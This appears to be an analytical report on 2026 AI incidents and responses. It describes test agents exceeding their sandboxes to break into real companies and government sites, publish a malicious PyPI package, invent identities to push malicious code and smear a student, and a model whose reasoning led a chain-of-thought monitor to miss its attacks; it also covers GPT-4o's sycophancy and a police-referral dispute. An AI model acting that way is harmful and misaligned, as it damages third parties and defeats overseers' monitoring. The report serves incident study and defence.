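Kwon also said that OpenAI is looking for other incidents by reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI's own models do much of the reading on around 7,000 dedicated GPUs. It costs more than $500,000 a day, which exceeds the value of the computing credits that METR and Redwood Research used for their entire investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Few organisations could afford such a review, and it is a poor substitute for detecting a break-in when it happens.

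OpenAI promised several changes:

- It will notify affected parties immediately, even with incomplete facts, and update them regularly.
- It will use the right channels, so that several parts of a government hear of an incident.
- It will intervene at once if it finds that its agents are capable of unauthorised actions.
- It will set up an Australian task force that includes independent local experts. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reported that the group will focus on better notification and coordination with the government.

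OpenAI now serves agents in its research environments stored copies of web pages. It also claims that its current monitors would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff. This is plausible, since an agent running commands on a government server is easier to recognise as misconduct than a note in a shared folder. But monitoring did not cause the delay after August 12.

### Did New South Wales hear within 48 hours?

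Within days of its public apology, OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent researching wildfires had used specially written queries to get non-public fire statistics from the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service. The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reported that OpenAI's new measures had allowed it to alert the state government within 48 hours.

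The dates broadly support this. OpenAI says it became aware of the activity on Tuesday, September 29. Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI notified the state's Premier's Department on Thursday, October 1, according to the department. The company informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and signals intelligence agency, the same day. However, only OpenAI can confirm when it became aware, and without exact times outsiders cannot tell whether the interval was slightly more or less than 48 hours.

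Two days is a large improvement on 29, and this time OpenAI told both the state government and a national agency. But it sent the notice only after two days of internal technical and legal review. Five days later, Kwon made a stricter promise that OpenAI would tell affected parties before it fully understood what had happened. If OpenAI had followed that rule in September, it could have told New South Wales on Tuesday.

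The 48 hours also exclude most of the delay. The incident probably took place in June, so at least three months passed before the state learned of it. The News listed real-time monitoring among the measures that made the quick notice possible, but monitoring introduced after June could not have detected the agent's actions as they happened. According to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026), OpenAI found the case during its wider review of misaligned activity. The New South Wales case is therefore evidence of faster notification after discovery, but not of faster discovery.

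### Making notification compulsory

In September, the Australian government set up a taskforce to investigate the Medicare breach, review cyber incidents involving AI and consider whether anyone had committed a criminal offence (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Government agencies also began a rapid review. The government is considering compulsory reporting of cyber incidents involving AI, and the breach has strengthened its case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

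Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. He said OpenAI had been trying to devise its own standard for voluntary notices and should have consulted more people about it. Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, was wary of AI companies that call for new regulation. She told White's publication, the IAPP, that some of them don't know how much existing law applies to them, and that cyber security rules are clearly relevant to what frontier developers do.

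A reporting deadline like those lawmakers have written in California, New York and the European Union would have shortened only some of the delays in this case. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. The 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach would have stayed the same, because a deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer no reason to look harder for breaches and might even give it a reason to look less.

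The law would also have to say where the notice goes. If OpenAI had met a 72-hour deadline by emailing the same inbox, Services Australia might still have taken a day and a half to find the message and another week to tell the Prime Minister's office. A single national contact point, staffed at all hours and required to alert the agency and the responsible minister, would remove that part of the delay. A developer's security team would also not have to work out which of a foreign government's many addresses is monitored.

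## Incidents in tests involving outside evaluators: Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI ran the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, so it had the logs, could stop the agent and could find out whose server the agent had entered. When another organisation builds or hosts a test for a developer, each may have only part of this information and control. The evaluator sees the network traffic, while the developer controls the model and may keep the transcripts. A victim who notices the intrusion may not know that either organisation is involved.

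In the summer of 2026, several developers ran into this problem through the same evaluator, Irregular, a security company that tests how well unreleased models can attack computer systems. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the work typically involves thousands of simulated attacks, with results due in 48 to 72 hours.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic started looking for incidents of its own after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. Staff began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests on July 23, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They soon found signs that Anthropic's model, Claude, had reached the internet, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By July 24, staff had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from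 April.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic supplied the model and told it in the prompt that there was no internet access, but Irregular supplied an environment that had it. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident from Irregular's tests.

| Model | What it did outside the test | What ended or limited it | Found |
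|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and user data, and deleted a user account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding | July |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, then used credentials stolen from one of the 15 systems that ran it to enter a security company | PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour | July |
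| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped | July |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to another organisation's machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its token budget | August |

Anthropic doesn't describe anyone there or at Irregular stepping in during these attacks. Neither company knew until July that the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular wants customers to agree on each test's setup in writing.

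Finding the incidents afterwards was also difficult. The first three involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. Before July, Anthropic generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample of these runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

The July review missed the fourth incident, which took place in January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts of those tests in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

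The fourth incident also included an early signal that software could easily have caught. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task as impossible, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to abort seven more times before the session ended. An alert after the second or third attempt would have shown staff that the test was broken, even if they did not know the model could reach the internet.

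### Who heard, and in what order

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three victims on Monday, July 27, three days after identifying the incidents. It reached two of the victims, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. It published its account on July 30 and had notified everyone affected by the time of its September report.

Anthropic should have called Irregular on July 23, although its three-day wait was short compared with Services Australia's 29 days. Irregular was also testing other developers' models, and any model it tested between July 23 and Monday could have escaped in the same way. Anthropic could have warned Irregular before knowing whether Claude had harmed anyone.

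Two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) said one of them had exploited a real website that shared its name with the fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI learned of this break-in through two other companies, eight days after disclosing another by its models.

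Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual activity before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In a second letter on September 2, he wrote that Anthropic had not addressed these questions and had not fully answered another about its rules for escalating incidents to leadership and reporting them to affected parties and the government. The public record shows what Anthropic did after it started looking, so it is still unclear whether the company had missed a warning before then.

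METR may be able to find out. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information with it. These terms are considerably broader than those METR and Redwood Research had during their six days at OpenAI.

### What Anthropic paused and changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the company's response. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for evaluators, and briefly paused internal ones. It also paused training on higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

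Anthropic's main change to escalation is a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its sandbox or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's August procedure gave staff 30 minutes to check an alert before pausing a run, whereas Anthropic's classifier acts before anyone checks. This is safer, but a false alarm ends a legitimate test. Anthropic doesn't specify who gets the alert, how quickly they must respond or who may restart the test.

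Anthropic is also tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings about training. Its automated monitors flag training environments that reward cheating, but human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives. OpenAI's on-call staff may have made a similar mistake on June 27.

The same post reports that Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, months before anyone found the break-ins. Researchers also rotated into security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous job. In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them.

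These precautions were expensive, and Anthropic admits that they did not cover evaluations, especially those run with outside companies. Its security team was protecting Anthropic's own systems. The tests were a danger to everyone else on the internet, but they looked harmless to Anthropic because they ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data.

Anthropic has also changed its view of the cause. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on what the model claimed to believe. Misalignment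 and an open connection need different fixes, so an investigation shouldn't end with an initial finding that the connection was the cause.

### Meta, Google and the evaluator's account

Meta disclosed its incident after the press reported it. Mann reported in The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident later the same day, according to The News. Willison quotes a CNN report that dates the confirmation to Wednesday, August 5, but Fortune (2026) dates The Information's story to Thursday.

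Meta's statement attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic also described a misconfiguration, but acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have checked the connection and the logs. It said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had already disclosed (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

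A misconfiguration let Muse Spark get online, but that doesn't explain why nobody at Meta noticed or who had agreed to the test conditions. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised concerns about real-time detection and about how the company authorises weaker safeguards during evaluations. The developer is responsible for those decisions even when an outside evaluator hosts the test.

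In August, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular listed Google as a customer. In September, Google became the last of the three companies to confirm an incident, which occurred in a May test that also involved Irregular.

Irregular published its account in August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had commented. It said its staff had checked the fictional company's name but missed the little-known real domain. It added that models went wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. It also said that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test.

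The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quoted security experts who were unimpressed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular treated several break-ins as a single incident because they shared a cause. The account did not give the total number of incidents or their dates.

Irregular also traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. A customer who believed Irregular might check only the tests that used the company name at issue. In Anthropic's case, that check would have found the Opus 4.7 attack but missed the malicious package.

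### When the evaluator finds the behaviour

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in July but detected and stopped it itself. The incident happened during a capture-the-flag exercise that AISI ran 122 times across seven models in its own research environment. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters.

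AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

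The maintainer refused, partly because Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, had warned that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent then used a fake account to discredit Demir. He had spotted the attack while the agent was still running, but he would have had trouble tracing it to AISI because the agent was posting under made-up identities.

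On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation started reading the agent's activity within minutes. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. On July 19, OpenAI had taken five and a half hours to begin ending its runs. AISI had an advantage because the people who understood the test were nearby and controlled the machines.

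AISI was much worse at detecting the behaviour than at responding to it. The behaviour had begun as early as July 25, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation live. The general security system might not have detected the behaviour if the agent had not used Tor. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

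AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its report on August 4, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. But OpenAI did not hear about the incident until August 3, six days after the alert. AISI could contain its own test without the developers, but other evaluators may have been running the same models with the same filters off, and they would have needed the warning on July 28.

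### What a testing contract should settle

In the new rules in its August post, Anthropic asks evaluators to seal the sandbox, verify it before every test, confirm that the task is solvable and state in the prompt what is off limits. A live monitor must end any run that leaves its permitted scope and alert a human. The rules don't specify whether that human works for Anthropic or the evaluator, or who contacts a victim. OpenAI planned to agree with its testers on stop conditions, notification and escalation, but had not yet published terms.

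A contract should require both parties to watch the test, because they can see different things. One of Anthropic's chain-of-thought monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. A network alarm doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use the model's reasoning. In a test that is supposed to be sealed, the evaluator can set the alarm to go off for any connection except the one to the model. Legitimate attacks on simulated machines wouldn't trigger it, which avoids much of the false-alarm problem that Irregular describes.

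This doesn't work if the test needs the internet. The evaluator could allow downloads from approved sites and block uploads, which would have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. The developer would still need to watch for subtler misuse, and both organisations would need somebody on call until the last run ends.

Either party should be able to stop a test without the other's consent. The evaluator can shut down the machines, and the developer can block requests to the model. An evaluator with a 72-hour deadline may hesitate to interrupt a customer's test, so the contract should extend the deadline after any good-faith stop. The model should also have a working way to give up, and using it should alert a person. Both parties should approve any restart. If the fault is in a shared environment, the evaluator should also suspend other customers' tests that use it.

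Notifying the victim is more complicated when one company tests several developers' models. Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" in the real company's system, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. Irregular confirms that different models attacked the same domain. The victim could therefore get several partial notices, or none if each developer assumed that another had sent one. Irregular says it "ensured" that affected parties were notified, but does not say who notified them or when.

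The evaluator is best placed to call the victim first in a case like this, because only it can see that several customers' models entered the same system. It should call on the day it identifies the victim, name a contact at each developer and say which logs exist. The developers should then supply the relevant transcripts, under terms agreed before the test. But an evaluator that depends on developers for business may want to play down an incident, and it may not be the first to find out. Whichever party discovers the break-in should therefore tell the other immediately, and the developer should call the victim if the evaluator has not done so by the end of the day.

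## Warnings before harm in deployed products: the GPT-4o update and the Tumbler Ridge account

In several of the 2026 break-ins, early signals never reached anyone who both understood them and could stop the model. OpenAI had a different problem in two earlier cases involving ChatGPT. In April 2025, it released a model update that some of its testers had doubts about. That June, it banned a user whose conversations described gun violence. Some employees reportedly urged the company's leaders to tell the police, but the leaders decided against it. The following February, the user killed eight people.

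### What the testers noticed

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch. The update of April 25, 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

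OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it was for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scoring the model on prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Comparing the new version with the old one among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testing | Letting experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
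| Safety evaluations | Mostly catching harm by malicious users, plus bad answers on subjects such as suicide | No failure reported |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Measuring whether the model agrees too readily | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

Some testers were concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. Others at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. The people deciding on the launch therefore had to weigh good scores against the testers' vague unease. They chose to launch because users in the test had responded well. OpenAI writes that "we" made the decision and doesn't identify anyone.

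OpenAI's decision to launch the update was easier to defend before the launch than after it. A few testers had misgivings they couldn't fully explain, while users preferred the updated model. Testers may well have had similar misgivings about updates that turned out fine, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. OpenAI could also undo the update if it went badly, whereas it could not undo an agent's break-in at another company.

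### Four days to undo it

The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched user feedback and other early signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying to avoid new faults.

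OpenAI limited the damage before fully fixing the problem, as Google's engineers do in an outage. The rollback went smoothly because OpenAI had an earlier version without the fault. But the full update ran for about two days before the first correction, in a product with 500 million weekly users. Having that many users made GPT-4o a critical model, even though it could not break into computer systems.

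OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers. The second, published on May 2, described the testers' doubts and the decision to launch. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on an outage.

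### Why the scores missed it

The update added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also counted thumbs ratings, among other things, so their favourable result was weaker evidence than it looked. If training had taught the model to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with people, the tests would have counted those extra thumbs-ups as an improvement.

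Averages can also hide a serious harm to a few people. For example, a hypothetical update might please most users slightly but encourage one in 1,000 to do something dangerous. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about ten such people, and they might rate the model highly because it agreed with them. A release to 500 million users would reach 500,000 such people.

Expert testers can notice this sort of problem because they read whole conversations and know how the model is supposed to behave. But their judgement is hard to check and varies from person to person, so giving them a veto would make launches depend heavily on individual taste. When testers say a model "feels off", a better response would be to delay the launch for a few days, ask them for the conversations that bothered them, and build a test around those. If the testers had collected examples of GPT-4o praising bad ideas,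 somebody would probably have recognised the pattern. A delay would have done little harm, since users already had a working version.

OpenAI's solution was to change what can block a launch. Its blocking tests had mostly covered malicious use, and it had tested for deception and hallucination (stating invented things as fact) mainly to track progress. In May 2025, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons not to launch, and to act on testers' impressions even when the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

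OpenAI made those plans in 2025 and has since changed its release process. It is unclear whether a tester's doubts about a model's personality can still delay a launch under the safety review OpenAI described in November 2026.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

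OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months before the shooting. She had described gun violence scenarios over several days in June 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's response in a letter to Canadian ministers. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

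The escalation itself seems to have worked. According to the Journal, whose article The Standard also reported on, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and some of them thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged leaders to make the report. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral.

In the lawsuits that followed, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account held this view, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

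### Who decided against calling the police

The complaints filed in September allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone in his public relations and policy department overruled the investigators to protect the company's image, and that Sam Altman approved the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes to be true but can't yet prove.

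Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the referral decision and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't name who made the decision or deny that investigators recommended a referral. The public record therefore supports the claim that staff disagreed and that leaders declined to call the police, but it doesn't establish which leaders made that decision or why.

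Some of the evidence may soon become public. On December 3, a federal judge refused to keep most of the ChatGPT conversations sealed and ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints without most of the redactions by December 8, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Readers will then be able to judge how explicit the threats were. They may have to wait longer for details of OpenAI's internal procedures. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to hand over records, including its policies and practices, but OpenAI went to court to challenge the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

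### The case for and against a referral

OpenAI had serious reasons for caution. It told the website Seek Your Sounds that it avoids over-enforcement partly because a police visit can distress the account holder. Novelists, worried parents and people with violent thoughts they will never act on all discuss violence with chatbots. In *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026), Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez said that current technology cannot reliably tell a writer working out a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. Law professor Chinmayi Sharma warned in the same article that automated monitoring might flag members of minority groups more often because of biases in its training data. People who expect the company to report them may also stop talking to chatbots about their mental health.

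OpenAI later added, in a November court filing, that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that she dropped from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025. This makes it less likely that reviewers could have predicted the attack on the school, but a person can pose a credible threat before choosing a target.

British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, disputes the privacy argument. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the province says OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. The policy didn't require OpenAI to call the police.

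The courts have yet to decide whether the law required OpenAI to act. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing among other things that it is not a licensed psychotherapist and so doesn't have a therapist's duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Kitson that under current law a chatbot doesn't have the "special relationship" with a user that a therapist has with a patient.

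### How certain should a developer be?

One way to think about a referral threshold is to compare the harm of staying silent with the harm of a false alarm. Let *p* be the chance that the user will carry out an attack, *q* the chance that a warning to the police would prevent it, *B* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of referring someone who was never going to attack anyone. A referral does more good than harm if

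*p* × *q* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a mass shooting does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless police visit, and that the police would prevent one attack in five. Calling the police and not calling them then carry equal expected harm when *p*, the chance of an attack, is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%, so a reviewer who thought there was a 1% chance should call.

However, at the break-even point, 200 of every 201 people referred would have been harmless. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could send the police many such cases, and the police would eventually take them less seriously, which lowers *q*. If people in distress stop confiding in the chatbot, *C* rises. Both effects raise the threshold. Reviewers also can't tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance by reading a conversation, so a real policy needs observable signs, such as access to weapons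 or repeated planning across several days.

The requirement that a threat be imminent is harder to justify. OpenAI was right in June 2025 that the threat was not imminent, since the attack was still eight months away. But requiring a threat to be both credible and imminent left OpenAI with no strong response to one that was credible and distant. An emergency call makes sense when somebody may attack tonight, while a danger that is months away gives the police more time to check whether the person has guns and to talk to the family.

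OpenAI's ban did little to reduce the danger. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and the system meant to catch returning users missed it. OpenAI found that account only after the police had released her name. Unless a company can recognise banned users when they return, banning someone who is planning violence mainly stops the company from seeing what they write next.

### Whether the call would have prevented the attack

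British Columbia claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That is possible, but the police already knew about Van Rootselaar. Lawyers for an American accused of conspiring in the attack say that the RCMP had returned her guns to her, and that relatives and friends bought her ammunition even after a psychiatric hospitalisation (CityNews, *Alleged Tumbler Ridge co-conspirator applies for release from jail*, 2026).

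Those lawyers are trying to spread responsibility away from their client, and the article doesn't say when the guns were returned. If they were returned after June 2025, a warning from OpenAI might have led the police to keep them; if earlier, it would have given the police a reason to look again. Either way, the police could have combined the conversations with what they knew about her guns and mental health, which OpenAI's reviewers probably could not see. Developers that wait until they are sure may therefore be waiting for information that only others have.

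### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a risk. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

OpenAI has hardly changed the wording of its threshold for notifying the police. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still promises to notify them of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the company now accepts less explicit evidence of such a risk. Trained reviewers look at flagged conversations in context, and the more serious cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. Mental health experts advise on the difficult ones. These changes should help with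 cases like this one, although a reviewer could still dismiss a credible threat because it isn't imminent.

O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months" before her February 26 letter, so OpenAI may have relaxed its criteria before the shooting. If it did, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, but she doesn't say whether anyone did this. A company that lowers its threshold should reopen the old cases it would now decide differently.

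Contact with the police has improved as well. According to the province, OpenAI met with British Columbia officials on February 11, the day after the shooting, and didn't mention the account. The next day, it asked the province for contact details for the RCMP. OpenAI says it approached the police proactively, but it evidently had no contact ready. It promised one in the February letter, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it had established a direct point of contact by late April. Altman apologised to the town that month for not alerting the police.

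### When reviewers and leaders disagree

The outcome in both cases depended on what happens by default when staff are worried and the people above them aren't convinced. For a model update, the default should be to wait, because users keep the old version and lose very little. OpenAI later adopted a similar default for dangerous agents, under which staff should pause a run that sets off an alert unless they can clear it.

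A police referral can't work that way, because it affects a person who may be innocent and OpenAI can't take it back as it did the GPT-4o update. But a manager who rejects the reviewers' recommendation should at least have to write down the reason and get a second opinion from someone who is trained to assess threats and has no responsibility for the company's public image. If OpenAI had kept such a record, it could have settled the dispute about Lehane much sooner.

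Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, doubts that companies can be trusted with these decisions. He told Bond that only the people who profit from the technology examine its safety systems, and he wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. Kitson describes another proposal, for independent bodies that would assess threats while protecting users' anonymity. A developer could send such a body the conversation without the user's name, then identify the user to the police only if the assessors recommended it. The assessors would need enough staff to answer within hours, and if a threat was imminent, the developer would have to call the police before consulting them.

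## What developers publish about their procedures and how outsiders grade them

Outsiders can't watch a company's staff triage an alert, but they can read the procedures it publishes. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and control the most severe risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Ten companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but only four scored that high for explaining what they do in an incident.

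### What six companies publish

Developers wrote some newer documents in response to legislation. In December 2025, shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it planned to comply. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the framework covers how the company responds to safety incidents and will also be used for other regulatory requirements. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

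An outsider who wants to hold Anthropic to a promise therefore needs to know which document contains it. METR notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it fails to comply with the framework it published under California's law. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not lead to that fine.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. Its new governance section mentions "escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight" but doesn't describe them or name anyone who runs them. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin. In May, a Google model was involved in an incident during a test with Irregular, and the framework didn't specify whom the evaluator should call.

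The table below compares six companies. The Google DeepMind column describes version 3.1. The other columns rely mainly on Stelling and colleagues' comments on 2025 documents, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Meta also has a newer document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. "Not published" means that the framework doesn't address the point, although the company may have internal rules. "Not checked" means that the framework may or may not address it.

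| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity levels for incidents | Not checked | Not published | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked, but it does grade models and hazards |
| Named roles | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not published | Chief Responsible AI Officer | A leadership team | Not checked | Risk teams, without named roles |
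| 24-hour cover | Not checked | Only as an example of a security measure | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Power to stop a model | Procedures for pausing training and restricting access | Approval before release, but no stated power to stop a run | Not checked | Stops development if safeguards fail | "May" shut a system down temporarily | Can restore an earlier version or withdraw the model |
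| Drills | Not checked | Not published | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | "Regular safety drills" |
| Outside notification | US government, if a model needs stronger protection | "Aims" to tell governments about some severe risks | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Other developers, in severe cases |
| Protected staff reporting | Whistleblowing procedure | Not published | Whistleblowing procedure | Not published in 2025 | Whistleblowing procedure | General communication channels only |

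For an on-call responder, the entries on stopping a model matter most, and several of them are vague. Google DeepMind requires an "appropriate governance function" to approve a release, which doesn't help someone who sees an agent misbehaving in a test at night. xAI says it "may" act, so the company can decide during the emergency whether to act at all.

The notification entries are also narrower than they look, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind both base notification on a model's capabilities. A model could break into a company's server without triggering either commitment if its developer had already judged its capabilities acceptable.

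### One criterion out of 65

Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it partly addresses it, and 75% if it addresses it in substantial detail. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

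Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices.

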